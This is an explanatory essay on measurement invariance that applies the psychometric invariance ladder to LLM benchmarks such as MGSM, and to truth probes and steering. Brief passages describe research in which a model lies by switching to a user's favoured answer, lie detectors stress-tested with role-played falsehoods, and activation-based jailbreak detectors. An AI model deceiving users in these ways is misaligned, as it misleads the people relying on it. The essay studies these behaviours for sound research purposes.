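# Testing whether an abstract variable means the same thing across datasets

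## One variable, many datasets

A measure has measurement invariance if it works the same way in every group researchers apply it to. In research on language models, the groups are usually datasets. Researchers often treat very different datasets as measurements of one quantity, such as the truth of a statement, the harmful intent behind a request or the ability to reason. Their conclusions depend on whether that quantity means the same thing in each dataset.

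One example is the search for a representation of truth inside a language model. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) limited "truth" to whether a factual statement is true or false. They used templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]" to write statements whose truth or falsehood nobody disputes, then added negated versions, number comparisons and translations of Spanish words. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to sort true statements from false ones using the model's internal state, and tested it on kinds of statement that were not in its training data.

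Later work widened the range of statements. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, go from "The city of Paris is in France" to "The city of Paris is not in Australia", then to lists in which the model has to count the German cities, and then to equations such as "37 + 15 = 52". Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, include deceptive answers. They ask a model a science question, then ask it again with a biography of a user who claims expertise and favours a particular answer. If the model switches to the user's answer, the new answer counts as a lie. A researcher who trains a probe on cities and applies it to all these datasets treats "true" as the same variable in each.

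The other case concerns test scores. MGSM (Multilingual Grade School Math) has 250 school word problems from an English collection, each taking two to eight steps to solve. *Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* (2022) introduced the benchmark, for which professional translators put the problems into ten more languages, including French, Chinese, Telugu and Swahili. Because every version has the same questions, evaluators can compare the percentages of correct answers across languages, as *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) notes. They can also average the eleven percentages and call the result "reasoning". In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested whether a question keeps its statistical properties when it is translated. They gave all eleven versions of MGSM to 102 language models, and seven language versions of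 Global MMLU, a test of knowledge in fields from business to medicine, to 103 models.

### Variables, indicators and activations

An abstract variable is a single high-level quantity that several datasets supposedly share, such as truth or reasoning ability. An indicator is something observable that researchers take to reflect an abstract variable, such as one solved problem, a percentage score on a whole benchmark or a number inside the network. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) contrasts benchmarks with rulers because a benchmark measures its object only indirectly, and the object itself has no definite metric. This indirectness is easy to miss with truth, because anyone can look up whether Paris is in France. Looking it up doesn't show how a model represents that fact, or whether it represents it at all.

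A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Llama-3.1-8B, the main model in Poulis and colleagues' experiments, has 32 layers, each producing 4,096 numbers per token. Such a list is a vector, which can be pictured as a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Moving the point in a given direction changes its numbers in fixed proportions, for example lowering one by twice as much as it raises another. Much work on the internals of language models rests on the hypothesis that some directions correspond to concepts people recognise, such as truth.

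Probes are a way to look for these directions. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) describes a probe as a simple function that researchers train on a network's activations to predict something a human can interpret. The language model itself stays frozen while they do so, a feature that the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) counts among the method's practical advantages. Poulis and colleagues take the activations at the full stop that ends a statement, because the network can gather information from the whole sentence there. They subtract the average activation of the training set, multiply each remaining number by a weight and add up the products. In symbols, the probability that the probe assigns to "true" is

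p = σ(w · (h − μ)),

where h is the activation vector, μ the training average, w the list of weights and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training picks the weights that best separate the true statements from the false. The list w is itself a vector, so it defines a direction, and Poulis and colleagues call it the truth direction of that layer. Marks and Tegmark also use a cruder recipe that needs no optimisation: the average activation of the true statements minus the average activation of the false ones.

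Researchers commonly judge a probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example, here a true statement, scores above a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect, and a value near 0 means the probe ranks the examples backwards. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding ten to every score in a dataset, or doubling them all, doesn't change it.

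A probe reads activations without changing them. If it predicts truth well, the network contains that information but may not use it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge care over what researchers conclude from presence alone. Researchers can use interventions to test whether the network uses the information. In steering, they add a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs and observe how the output changes. For instance, Ying and colleagues steer along truth directions and measure the model's confidence in correct answers relative to incorrect ones.

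### Four uses of a shared variable

Someone who gives several datasets the same label assumes that their differences are incidental. For example, they assume that statements about cities and statements about sums differ in topic, but that "true" means the same thing in both. How much of this must hold depends on what they do next.

The most common step is to pool the data, either by training one probe on everything or by averaging scores. A pooled probe requires a single direction that places true statements above false ones in every dataset, but the datasets can otherwise differ a good deal. An average requires more, because it determines how much a gain in one part offsets a loss in another. In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) use the example of the original English MMLU, which has 1,763 questions on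 law and 303 on chemistry. In a simple average over questions, a gain of ten percentage points in law therefore cancels a loss of 58 points in chemistry. If the average is supposed to measure general intelligence, this weighting needs a justification, and Sühr and colleagues see no a priori reason for law to count nearly six times as much as chemistry.

Comparing average scores across datasets requires more than ranking statements correctly within each one. Suppose a truth probe gives true statements about cities a score of about 2 and false ones about −2, while true equations score about 7 and false ones about 3. The ranking within each dataset is perfect. But if half the statements in each are true, the average score is 0 for cities and 5 for equations, because the two sets of scores have different zero points. A reader who took the averages at face value would wrongly conclude that more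 of the equations were true.

The same problem arises when comparing Swahili with English on MGSM. A lower Swahili average may mean that the models reason less well in Swahili, or that a translation error made some problems harder than the originals. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) therefore formally requires evidence of invariance whenever researchers interpret a gap between group averages as a real difference in the underlying quantity. Invariance makes scores comparable but does not require them to be equal, as *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues, 2023) explains. Without invariance, equal scores can also hide a true difference.

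A third use is to apply a decision threshold from one dataset to another. In the invented example, a threshold of 0 classifies every statement about cities correctly but labels every equation true, although the AUROC is 1 in both datasets. This matters in practice for detectors that raise an alarm. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) examines detectors that use a model's activations to catch jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round the model's safety training. The operator sets the threshold on a sample of harmless text to keep false alarms within a fixed limit, say one harmless request in a hundred. The study then checks whether the same threshold stays within that limit on harmless text from another source. Matching average scores would not guarantee this, because false alarms come from the harmless requests with the highest scores, so the spread of the scores has to carry over as well.

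Finally, a researcher may reuse an intervention by finding a direction in statements about cities, then steering along it while the model does arithmetic or answers a user who wants flattery. For this to carry over, the direction must play a part in how the model produces its answer, and a push of a given size should have the same effect in the new dataset as in the old. A high AUROC establishes neither condition, since a direction that separates true equations from false ones may play no part in the model's answer. A shared zero point matters less here than it does for a threshold, as long as the researcher only adds a fixed amount to the existing activation.

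### A shared label and a shared variable

People choose a dataset's name, and that name doesn't establish what the dataset measures. Psychologists use the term "jingle fallacy" for mistaking two distinct phenomena for one because they share a name. *Detecting jingle and jangle fallacies* (Hanfstingl, Oberleiter and colleagues, 2024) traces the fallacy to Thorndike in 1904.

"Truth" can mean many different things. The collection that Ying and colleagues assembled includes "A triangle has three sides", which is true by definition, and "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor", which is true only within a novel. It also includes "I told the jury the correct information", which gets the positive label because telling a jury the correct information is the right thing to do, regardless of whether anyone did so. Lies are also difficult to define. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski,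 Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) have models play characters such as a staunch flat-earther. When the character asserts that the Earth is flat, the statement fits the role but contradicts what the same model says as an ordinary assistant. They label it a lie and say openly that they chose to do so for safety, because a user who reads the falsehood is exposed to it whatever the model's internal reason for producing it.

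Even with an agreed definition, a probe could pick up something other than what the label describes. Marks and Tegmark give the example of "close association". Beijing and China are closely associated, so in a dataset of plain statements about cities, the true ones tend to join names that belong together. Inserting "not" into every statement reverses the pattern, because the true statements now join names that have little to do with each other. A probe that tracked association would look like a truth probe on the plain statements but would get the negated ones backwards, even though the "true" and "false" labels are correct in both datasets.

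Von Klinski and colleagues build datasets to expose variables that usually accompany truth. In one, the model gets a sum such as 7 + 6 and an instruction to put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer appears in round brackets and the wrong one in square brackets, so only the wrong answer follows the instruction. They build similar tests for how probable an answer is in its context and for what a character privately believes.

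Test scores are open to the same doubt. A word problem in Telugu requires both arithmetic and the ability to read Telugu, and the percentage correct does not separate the two. The description of what a test measures can also change even when its questions don't. Sühr and colleagues recall that MMLU's creators presented it as a measure of the knowledge a model acquires in initial training, and that the paper on a successor, MMLU-Pro, later listed MMLU among benchmarks of "general intelligence".

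A failed transfer is weaker evidence against a shared variable than it may seem. Ying and colleagues point out that a probe trained on one dataset can miss a direction common to several datasets because it learned something more local that worked just as well in training. So neither a common name nor a single failed transfer is enough to settle whether the datasets share a variable.

### Where the question comes from

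Researchers in psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, faced this problem long before language models existed, when they wanted to compare questionnaire results across countries. Leitgöb and colleagues illustrate it with attitudes to immigration in Germany and the United States, measured by whether people agree that their country should welcome immigrants, support them on arrival and encourage them to come. If one of these questions works differently in the two countries, a gap between the national averages may be an artefact of the questionnaire. The standard way to check is a sequence of increasingly strict tests, for configural, metric and scalar invariance. Researchers have applied the idea to language models since 2023, when Sühr, Samadi and colleagues used it to study personality questionnaires written for humans, in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for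 Large Language Models*. *mmPISA-bench* (2026) uses questions from PISA, the international school assessment, to test models in 43 languages. PISA's organisers translate and validate each question using procedures meant to keep it comparable across countries.

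## The invariance ladder in psychometrics

Psychometricians call an abstract variable a latent variable, because nobody can observe it directly. Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, gave the definition of invariance that they still start from, and credited it to an earlier paper by Mellenbergh. He had in mind people taking tests. Their scores are invariant across groups if

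F(x | η, g) = F(x | η),

where x stands for a person's scores on the indicators, η (eta) for the person's level on the abstract variable, g for the person's group and F for the distribution of scores. In words, people at the same level of the abstract variable have the same distribution of scores whichever group they belong to. For someone who already knows η, learning the group adds nothing to a prediction of the scores.

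The groups may still differ in η itself, and Meredith assumes they do, because otherwise the problem would be trivial. Whether invariance holds depends on how a researcher forms the groups. A test that works the same way for men and women may stop doing so once the researcher divides each sex by age. Meredith regards invariance as a very useful idealisation that nobody can conclusively establish in practice.

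The equation covers the whole distribution, including its spread and shape. Sočan (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, considers this requirement both too restrictive and too hard to check. Researchers usually test narrower conditions, stated within a simple model of how scores arise.

### The factor model

In the linear factor model, each indicator rises in a straight line with the abstract variable:

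x = τ_g + Λ_g η + ε.

Here τ_g lists the intercepts in group g, which are the expected scores when η is zero. Λ_g lists the loadings, which are the changes in the expected scores when η rises by one unit. The residual ε is the rest of each score, including random error. Residuals average zero and are uncorrelated across indicators.

Since nobody observes η, a researcher cannot plot these lines and compare them. What the researcher can observe is each group's average on every indicator and the covariances, which measure how far two indicators rise and fall together. If η has mean α_g and variance ψ_g in group g, the model implies

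μ_g = τ_g + Λ_g α_g for the averages, and

Σ_g = Λ_g ψ_g Λ_g′ + Θ_g for the variances and covariances,

where Θ_g contains the residual variances. The second equation is simpler than it looks. The covariance between two indicators is the product of their loadings, multiplied by the variance of η. Intercepts appear only in the equation for the averages, so an analysis of covariances alone can never detect a difference in intercepts. Meredith therefore insisted that researchers model the averages too.

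An invented test has four indicators, with loadings of 1.0, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6 and intercepts of zero. A person with η = 1 has expected scores equal to the loadings, which average 0.8. A person with η = 0 has an expected average of 0. If the loadings and intercepts are the same in groups A and B, people with the same η have the same expected average in either group.

### The four rungs

The ladder constrains the parameters of this model to be equal across groups, one set at a time. In the table, the comparisons between groups follow Leitgöb and colleagues, and the entries about individuals follow Sočan.

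| Rung | Equal in every group | What researchers may compare | What they may not yet compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which indicators reflect the variable | No amounts | Slopes, averages, individuals |
| Metric | Also the loadings | Covariances and regression slopes in raw units | Averages, individuals |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Also group averages on the abstract variable | Individuals with the same total score |
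| Strict | Also the residual variances | The same as under scalar invariance | Individuals with the same total score, unless the groups also have equal means and variances on the abstract variable |

The names vary between authors. Many call metric invariance "weak" and scalar invariance "strong". Meredith's "strong factorial invariance" is scalar invariance, but his "weak measurement invariance" is a different condition from metric invariance. It concerns the averages and covariances of the scores at each level of the abstract variable.

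**Configural invariance**, as Meredith defines it, requires the zero loadings to be in the same places in every group and the other loadings to have the same signs. With one abstract variable and four indicators, a single variable must account for all the covariances within each group. A researcher can check this without knowing η by comparing products of covariances. If η has a variance of 1 in the invented test, the covariance of indicators 1 and 2 is 0.8 and that of indicators 3 and 4 is 0.48, so their product is 0.384. The other two ways of pairing the indicators give the same product. If indicators 3 and 4 also shared some other variable, their covariance would change and the first product would no longer match the other two.

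*Assessing measurement invariance of familism and parental respect across race/ethnicity in adolescents* uses the word "fussy" to show how invariance can fail. A fussy person is picky in British English but easily upset in American English, so a question containing the word would probably measure different things in the two countries.

Configural invariance alone does not let researchers compare amounts of η across groups, because a unit of η may still add two points to an indicator in one group and one point in another. But unequal loadings do not always mean that an indicator works differently. Meredith describes indicators that follow the same S-shaped curve for everybody. A straight line fits well both in a group from the middle of the range and in a group from the upper end, but its slope is smaller in the upper group because the curve flattens there. The researcher then finds the same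 pattern with different loadings, although each indicator depends on the abstract variable in the same way in both groups.

**Metric invariance** requires equal loadings, which give the groups a common unit. In the immigration example of Leitgöb and colleagues, a researcher could then ask whether attitudes change more with each year of age in Germany than in the United States.

Suppose now that the first loading in group B is 0.5 instead of 1.0. The four loadings in B then average 0.675, against 0.8 in A. At η = 0 the expected average score is 0 in both groups. At η = 1 it is 0.8 in A and 0.675 in B, a gap of 0.125 between people who are equal on the abstract variable. At η = 2 the gap doubles, and at η = −1 it reverses, so that people in B appear to be ahead. If both groups happened to average zero on the abstract variable, their average scores would match, and comparing them would not reveal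 the different loading. But a training course that raised everyone by one unit of η would still seem about 16% less effective in B.

**Scalar invariance.** Equal loadings are not enough for comparing averages. If we restore the first loading in B and instead raise the fourth intercept there by 0.4, everyone in B gains 0.4 points on one of the four indicators, so the average score is 0.1 higher at every level of η. The groups do not truly differ, and the covariances are the same as before.

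A true difference could produce the same gap. If B were 0.125 units higher on the abstract variable, its average score would also rise by 0.1, because the loadings average 0.8. The overall averages therefore cannot distinguish the two explanations, but the separate indicators can. A true difference of 0.125 raises the four indicators in proportion to their loadings, by 0.125, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.075. The altered intercept raises the fourth by 0.4 and leaves the rest alone. A test of scalar invariance looks for the proportional pattern, since with equal loadings and intercepts

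μ_B − μ_A = Λ(α_B − α_A).

Every gap between the groups' averages must then come from the abstract variable, and researchers may compare the groups' means on it.

Meredith's own data were consistent with equal loadings for men and women, but not with equal intercepts on every test. He analysed twelve cognitive tests taken by 86 women and 71 men aged about 53, using a model with three abstract variables. The model fitted well when the loadings were the same for both sexes and the intercepts of some tests could differ. The chi-square statistic, a measure of misfit, was 143 on 129 degrees of freedom (p = 0.18). When Meredith required every difference between the sexes to come from the three abstract variables, chi-square rose to 191 on 137 degrees of freedom (p = 0.002). One of the tests with a sex difference that these variables did not explain was called Information, and he attributed that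 difference to the men in the sample being better educated.

Meredith thought that item bias usually comes from another variable that the test's makers did not set out to measure, such as education. In the invented test, the fourth indicator might also depend on such a variable, with a loading of 0.4. If group B averaged one unit higher on that variable, its average on the fourth indicator would be 0.4 points higher, which is the difference that looked like a changed intercept. The same indicator can therefore be biased between two groups but unbiased between two others with equal averages on the unwanted variable.

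**Strict invariance.** Researchers disagree about whether residual variances need to be equal. Leitgöb and colleagues note that most applied studies do not test for this equality, because unequal residual variances do not affect comparisons of group means or of slopes between abstract variables. Wu, Li and Zumbo treat strict invariance as necessary for comparing a construct across groups. Meredith, who was thinking of selection, called it essential for anyone who uses tests in practice. If scores are noisier in one group, equally qualified applicants from the two groups have different chances of passing a cut-off, even though their expected scores are the same.

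The disagreement is partly about what people want to compare. Leitgöb and colleagues have groups in mind, and scalar invariance is enough for comparing those. An employer or a clinician compares individuals, and sees their scores rather than their levels on the abstract variable, η. Sočan proves that scalar invariance does not guarantee that two people from different groups with the same total score have the same expected level on η. The groups must also have equal means on η and equal reliability, meaning the share of the variance in total scores that comes from η (the coefficient omega).

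Suppose that both groups in the invented test have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on η, and that the residual variances of the four indicators sum to 2.56 in A and 10.24 in B. The reliability is then 0.8 in A and 0.5 in B. For someone with a total score of 3.2, Sočan's formula gives an expected η of 0.8 in A and 0.5 in B, because more of a high score in B is likely to be luck. Equal residual variances would remove this discrepancy, but the expected η would still differ if the group means differed. With a reliability of 0.8 in both groups and a mean one unit higher in B, a person from B would have an expected η 0.2 higher than a person from A with the same score. The formula adjusts each person's estimate towards their group's mean, and the adjustment is smaller when the test is more reliable.

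### Fixing the scale

So far, the values of η in the invented test have been known. In real data, the abstract variable has no unit or zero until a researcher chooses them. Doubling every value of η and halving every loading leaves all the expected scores unchanged. So does adding 1 to every value of η and subtracting each indicator's loading from its intercept. Infinitely many sets of parameters therefore fit the data equally well, and the software cannot estimate a unique set until the researcher fixes the unit and the zero.

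One common way to set the abstract variable's scale is to choose one indicator as a marker and set its loading to 1 and its intercept to 0. The abstract variable then takes on the marker's units. Another is to give the abstract variable a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in a reference group. A third, effects coding, requires the loadings to average 1 and the intercepts to average 0. In *Assessing the Measurement Equivalence of a set of Items*, Braeken and van Laar prefer effects coding for judging single items because it puts the abstract variable on the average scale of all the indicators.

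Within one group, the choice of scale matters no more than the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. With several groups, a researcher who sets the scale separately in each may be using Celsius in one and Fahrenheit in another. Requiring equal loadings gives the groups a common unit, and also requiring equal intercepts gives them a common zero point.

Klopp and Klößner (2023), in *Scaling Metric Measurement Invariance Models*, show that the overall test of metric invariance can detect unequal loadings even when they belong to the marker, whose loading the researcher sets to 1 in every group. Textbooks have warned that the test could miss them. Klopp and Klößner simulated two groups and six indicators, two of which had different loadings in the two groups. They fitted the metric model to ten samples, using each indicator in turn as the marker and then the other two scaling methods. Within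 each sample, the misfit was identical under all eight choices. They also prove that this must be so, because a researcher can convert the estimates from one scale to another without changing the covariances that the model implies.

The choice of marker does affect which indicator appears faulty. In the earlier example, group B's first loading is halved, so its loadings are 0.5, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6. If a researcher uses the first indicator as the marker and lets the other loadings differ between groups, the estimated loadings in B are 1.0, 1.6, 1.6 and 1.2. The faulty indicator looks sound, and the loadings of the three sound ones seem to have doubled. If both groups have a true mean of 1, the estimated mean in B is 0.5, so the choice of marker creates a false difference between the group means.

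A marker with an unequal intercept can create or hide a difference in the same way. Suppose the researcher fixes the zero point with the fourth indicator, which has 0.4 extra points in B. Those points then count as part of the abstract variable. Because the indicator's loading is 0.6, they raise B's apparent mean by 0.4/0.6 ≈ 0.67 units of η relative to A's. B would appear higher than A if the groups were equal, and equal to A if it were really 0.67 units lower.

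### Differences that no test can detect

A test of equal loadings or intercepts can detect a problem in these examples because one indicator is out of line with the others. It cannot detect a problem if all the indicators change together. Klößner and Klopp (2017), in *Metric Measurement Invariance of Latent Variables*, simulated data with six indicators whose loadings in the second group were all 4/7 of those in the first. The abstract variable had a variance of 1 in the first group and 1.3 in the second. With 500 people in each group, the standard test rejected metric invariance in 57 of 1,000 simulated datasets, which is about the false alarm rate expected when the loadings are equal.

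More data would not have helped, because loadings 4/7 as large with a variance of 1.3 imply exactly the same covariances as equal loadings with a variance of (4/7)² × 1.3, or about 0.42. The two descriptions differ only in the unit of the abstract variable. A test of metric invariance therefore shows only that the loadings keep the same ratios to one another in every group. Concluding that the loadings themselves are equal requires an assumption.

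That assumption can change a study's conclusions. In another simulation, Klößner and Klopp gave the abstract variable the same variance in both groups but kept the smaller loadings in the second. Metric invariance passed the test in 942 of the 1,000 datasets, and in all of those a further test wrongly showed that the variances differed. When they made the variance in the second group three times as large, the smaller loadings almost exactly cancelled the increase, and the further test found a difference in only 44 of 946 datasets.

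They also constructed an example with three groups and six indicators in which the data cannot show which loadings are equal. Depending on the choice of units, the indicators with the same loading in all three groups are the first alone, the second through fourth, the fifth and sixth, or none. All four descriptions fit equally well. The data show which indicators' loadings change by the same proportion between groups, but the researcher needs a theory or earlier results to decide which loadings did not change.

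The zero point has the same weakness. Suppose group B's four intercepts in the invented test rise by 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3, which is half of each indicator's loading. The average score in B rises by 0.4. A true difference of 0.5 units would raise the indicators by the same amounts, so the data pass the check for scalar invariance and the researcher reports a difference on the abstract variable. However many people take the test, the researcher cannot distinguish a true difference from a bias that affects every indicator in proportion to its loading.

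### Counting degrees of freedom

A model can fail a test only if it has fewer free parameters than there are numbers to fit. The difference is its degrees of freedom, and each one is a way the data could contradict the model. With four indicators and two groups, each group supplies 4 averages, 4 variances and 6 covariances, so there are 28 numbers to fit.

The configural model has 4 loadings, 4 intercepts and 4 residual variances in each group, plus the mean and variance of η. Fixing the unit and the zero point removes two of these 14 numbers, which leaves 12 in each group and 24 in all. The two groups together have 28 observed means, variances and covariances, so the model has 28 − 24 = 4 degrees of freedom. The two in each group correspond to the requirement that the three products of covariances match.

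The metric model sets B's four loadings equal to A's, which removes four parameters to estimate. But equal loadings give η the same unit in B as in A, so the researcher no longer has to fix the unit in B and can estimate the variance of η there, which adds one parameter. This leaves three fewer parameters to estimate and gives the model 7 degrees of freedom. Klopp and Klößner give the general formula for this reduction as (G − 1)(p − m), for G groups, p indicators and m abstract variables, which here is (2 − 1)(4 − 1) = 3.

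Setting the intercepts equal likewise removes four free parameters and adds one, the mean of η in B, so the scalar model has 10 degrees of freedom. Setting the residual variances equal removes four more and adds none, so the strict model has 14. At each step the researcher checks whether the fit has worsened by more than chance would explain, though researchers disagree on how much worse is too much.

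With only three indicators, the configural model would estimate as many parameters as there are observed averages and covariances. It would therefore have no degrees of freedom and would reproduce those values exactly, as Braeken and van Laar point out for a reading test with three passages. The same is true of the three immigration questions, so a good fit at the configural rung would not be evidence that they reflect one attitude in either country.

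The formula for the metric step also shows why researchers can't test a single loading on its own. If they require only one of the four indicators to have equal loadings across datasets, p is 1 and the step adds no degrees of freedom. Changing the unit of the abstract variable in B can always satisfy this requirement, so the model fits exactly as well as the configural one. With two indicators the requirement can fail, because a change of unit multiplies both loadings by the same number and leaves their ratio unchanged.

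## Translating the ladder to language models

The factor model requires cases to measure, indicators that vary from case to case, and groups to compare. Meredith's cases were people, his indicators were cognitive tests and his groups were the two sexes. Researchers studying language models can choose cases, indicators and groups in three ways, depending on whether their data are benchmark answers, activations or the effects of interventions. The last two columns of the table are an adaptation, because psychometricians did not design the ladder for activations or interventions.

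| Role | Benchmark data | Activation data | Intervention data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | Language models | Inputs, such as statements | Runs of a model with altered activations |
| Indicators | Items | Activation coordinates | The output after the change |
| Abstract variable | The model's ability | A property of the input, such as truth | The value the change should produce |
| Source of its value | Inference from the answers | The researcher's label | The researcher's choice of intervention |
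| Groups | Language versions, prompt formats | Datasets | Datasets |
| Loading | How sharply success on an item rises with ability | A coordinate's average for true statements minus its average for false ones | The change in output when the value rises by one unit |
| Intercept | Expected success on an item at zero ability | A coordinate's average for false statements | The output when the value is zero |

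Benchmark data come closest to the original design, with language models in place of people. Sühr and colleagues point out that this reverses the roles in research on fairness in machine learning, where the model is the instrument and people are the subjects. Because each answer is either right or wrong, researchers usually replace the straight line with an item response model, a curve that gives the probability of a right answer at each level of ability.

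*Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) lists robust reasoning, a memorised pattern and the retrieval of a similar training example among the possible causes of a right answer. If the English items mostly reflect reasoning and the Telugu items mostly reflect the ability to read Telugu, the two versions fail at the configural rung, whatever their average scores.

With activation data, the researcher usually studies a single model and feeds it many inputs. One layer of Llama-3.1-8B supplies 4,096 indicators for each statement. Because these indicators come from the model, a finding that two datasets share a variable may not hold in another model.

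In intervention data, each case is a run in which the researcher has changed the model's activations, for example by steering or by an interchange intervention, which copies in activations from another input. The indicator might be the model's preference for the correct answer over an incorrect one, recorded as log-odds or as a probability. Suppose a push along a truth direction always adds 1 to the log-odds of the correct answer. This raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but a probability of 95% only to 98%. The loadings are equal in log-odds but very unequal in probabilities, so a researcher who recorded probabilities would report a failure of metric invariance that comes from the choice of scale.

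### The same models in every group

A survey of attitudes in Germany and the United States reaches different people in each country, but benchmark evaluators usually give every version of a test to the same models, as Dhar and colleagues did with the eleven versions of MGSM. The closest human parallel is a study that tests the same children at several ages. The Change Lab's tutorial *Longitudinal Factor Analysis* (2024) works through all four rungs for such repeated measurements.

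When both groups contain the same models, a gap between their averages cannot come from one group having better models. But a model may still be less able in one group, and whether this counts as a true difference depends on how the researcher defines the variable. If "reasoning" is a capacity that a model has regardless of the question's language, each model has the same level of it in every version, so a lower Swahili average must come from measurement. If the variable is reasoning in Swahili, the gap may be a true difference. Dhar and colleagues avoid assuming equal ability by using anchors, items whose difficulty rank changes little between languages, to put the languages on a common scale.

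The repeated design also makes the data less independent than they appear. A model that was trained on a problem and its solution may solve it in several languages, so its advantage on that item carries over from group to group. Analysts of repeated measurements usually allow for this dependence by letting an indicator's residuals correlate across occasions.

The models are also related to one another. Sühr and colleagues note that the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, lists about 4,500 models, many of them built on a very small number of pretrained ones. A hundred such models may provide much less information than a hundred unrelated test-takers. Researchers have not agreed whether one model should count as an individual or as a population, since its answers vary with the persona a prompt gives it. It is also unclear which population a sample of models represents. Dhar and colleagues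 took the leaderboard's top instruction-tuned models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, so their estimates may not hold for larger ones.

*The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) shows how much the unit of analysis can matter. In a study of probes across seventeen languages, the result was null when each language was treated as one observation. Treating each pair of languages as one observation would have given p = 0.0006, but the 136 pairs are far from independent because each language appears in sixteen of them.

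Researchers on language models have one advantage over psychologists. They can change the order of the answer options and observe the effect on the same model, or give several models the same extra training on a task before testing them. Sühr and colleagues think such experiments can avoid some of the limits of human testing. For example, if reordering the options changes a model's score, the change cannot come from the model's ability, which stayed the same.

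### Labels in place of inferred values

Psychometricians infer the abstract variable from the way indicators vary together. A researcher with activation data instead writes z = 1 beside "The city of Paris is in France" and z = 0 beside a false statement. The model for the activations in dataset g is then

h = τ_g + λ_g z + ε,

where h is the activation vector, and τ_g and λ_g are the lists of intercepts and loadings for its coordinates. The researcher can estimate both by simple averaging. The average activation of the false statements gives τ_g, and the average of the true statements minus the average of the false ones gives λ_g. Marks and Tegmark's cruder recipe for a truth direction is therefore also an estimate of the loadings.

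The labels fix the unit and the zero point, so the researcher can compare even a single coordinate's loading across datasets, which is impossible with an inferred variable. But this comparison works only if the step from false to true is equally large in every dataset.

Suppose a network represents its confidence in each statement on a scale from 0 to 1, and its activations depend on this confidence in the same way everywhere. For statements about cities, the confidence averages 0.95 when they are true and 0.05 when they are false. For harder statements about sums, it averages 0.7 and 0.3. The difference between true and false statements is therefore 0.9 for cities and 0.4 for sums, so every estimated loading for the sums is 44% of its counterpart for the cities. The researcher would report unequal loadings, although the activations measure confidence identically in both datasets. When all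 loadings shrank by the same proportion in Klößner and Klopp's simulations, the change went undetected. With labels, a researcher can detect such a change but can't tell whether it lies in the measurement or in the variable.

The same label may also stand for different things in different datasets. *PRISM* (2026) tests probes on networks that process images of tissue samples. The probes transferred with an AUROC near 0.5 between datasets that defined the label differently, and with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.996 between hospitals that shared one definition. The low figure comes from only four pairs of datasets, compared with twenty pairs of hospitals, and the pairs may differ in other ways. Still, a researcher who saw only the failed transfers could easily have blamed the networks instead of the differing definitions.

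Coding truth as 0 or 1 also places all statements on one line. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) estimated separate "is true" and "is false" directions in 16 models. On a single line, these would point in exactly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −1, but they were less opposed, especially with the probe that generalised better. The problem cannot appear in the averages of a dataset containing only true and false statements, because a straight line passes through any two points. It can appear once the researcher adds statements that are neither true nor false, since their average need not lie on that line.

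### What a fixed probe reads

A probe reduces the thousands of activation coordinates to one score. If a researcher trains its weights w on one dataset and then keeps them fixed, its score in dataset g is

w·h = w·τ_g + (w·λ_g)z + w·ε.

The probe described earlier also subtracts the average of its training set, but we can leave this out because it shifts every score in every dataset by the same amount. The term w·τ_g is the offset, the average score of the negatives. The term w·λ_g is the gain, the average score of the positives minus that of the negatives. The last term is noise.

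To find the AUROC, take one positive and one negative at random from the same dataset and subtract the negative's score from the positive's. Both scores contain the offset, so it cancels. What remains is the gain plus the difference between two noise terms. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s in both classes, that difference has standard deviation s√2. The positive scores higher with probability

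AUROC = Φ(gain / (s√2)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The AUROC therefore depends only on the ratio of gain to noise. A threshold t works differently. A negative exceeds it with probability 1 − Φ((t − offset)/s), and a positive with probability 1 − Φ((t − offset − gain)/s), so the offset matters in both cases.

In the following invented example, a researcher sets a threshold of 1 on dataset A and applies it unchanged to four others.

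| Dataset | Offset | Gain | Noise | AUROC | Negatives above 1 | Positives above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.998 | 2.3% | 97.7% |
| B | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.998 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| C | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0.998 | 15.9% | 99.9% |
| D | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.760 | 30.9% | 69.1% |
| E | 0 | −2 | 0.5 | 0.002 | 2.3% | under 0.1% |

The probe separates the classes in B as well as it does in A, but B's negatives score 3 on average, and almost all of them exceed the threshold. Moving the threshold to 4 would restore the error rates of A. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) reports a similar result. AUROC fell only from 0.952 within domains to 0.943 across them, but a threshold from one domain gave far too many false alarms in some others.

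In C, both the gain and the noise are double those in A, so the AUROC is the same. A researcher who compared AUROCs would miss that the units differ, since the same step from false to true moves the score twice as far in C.

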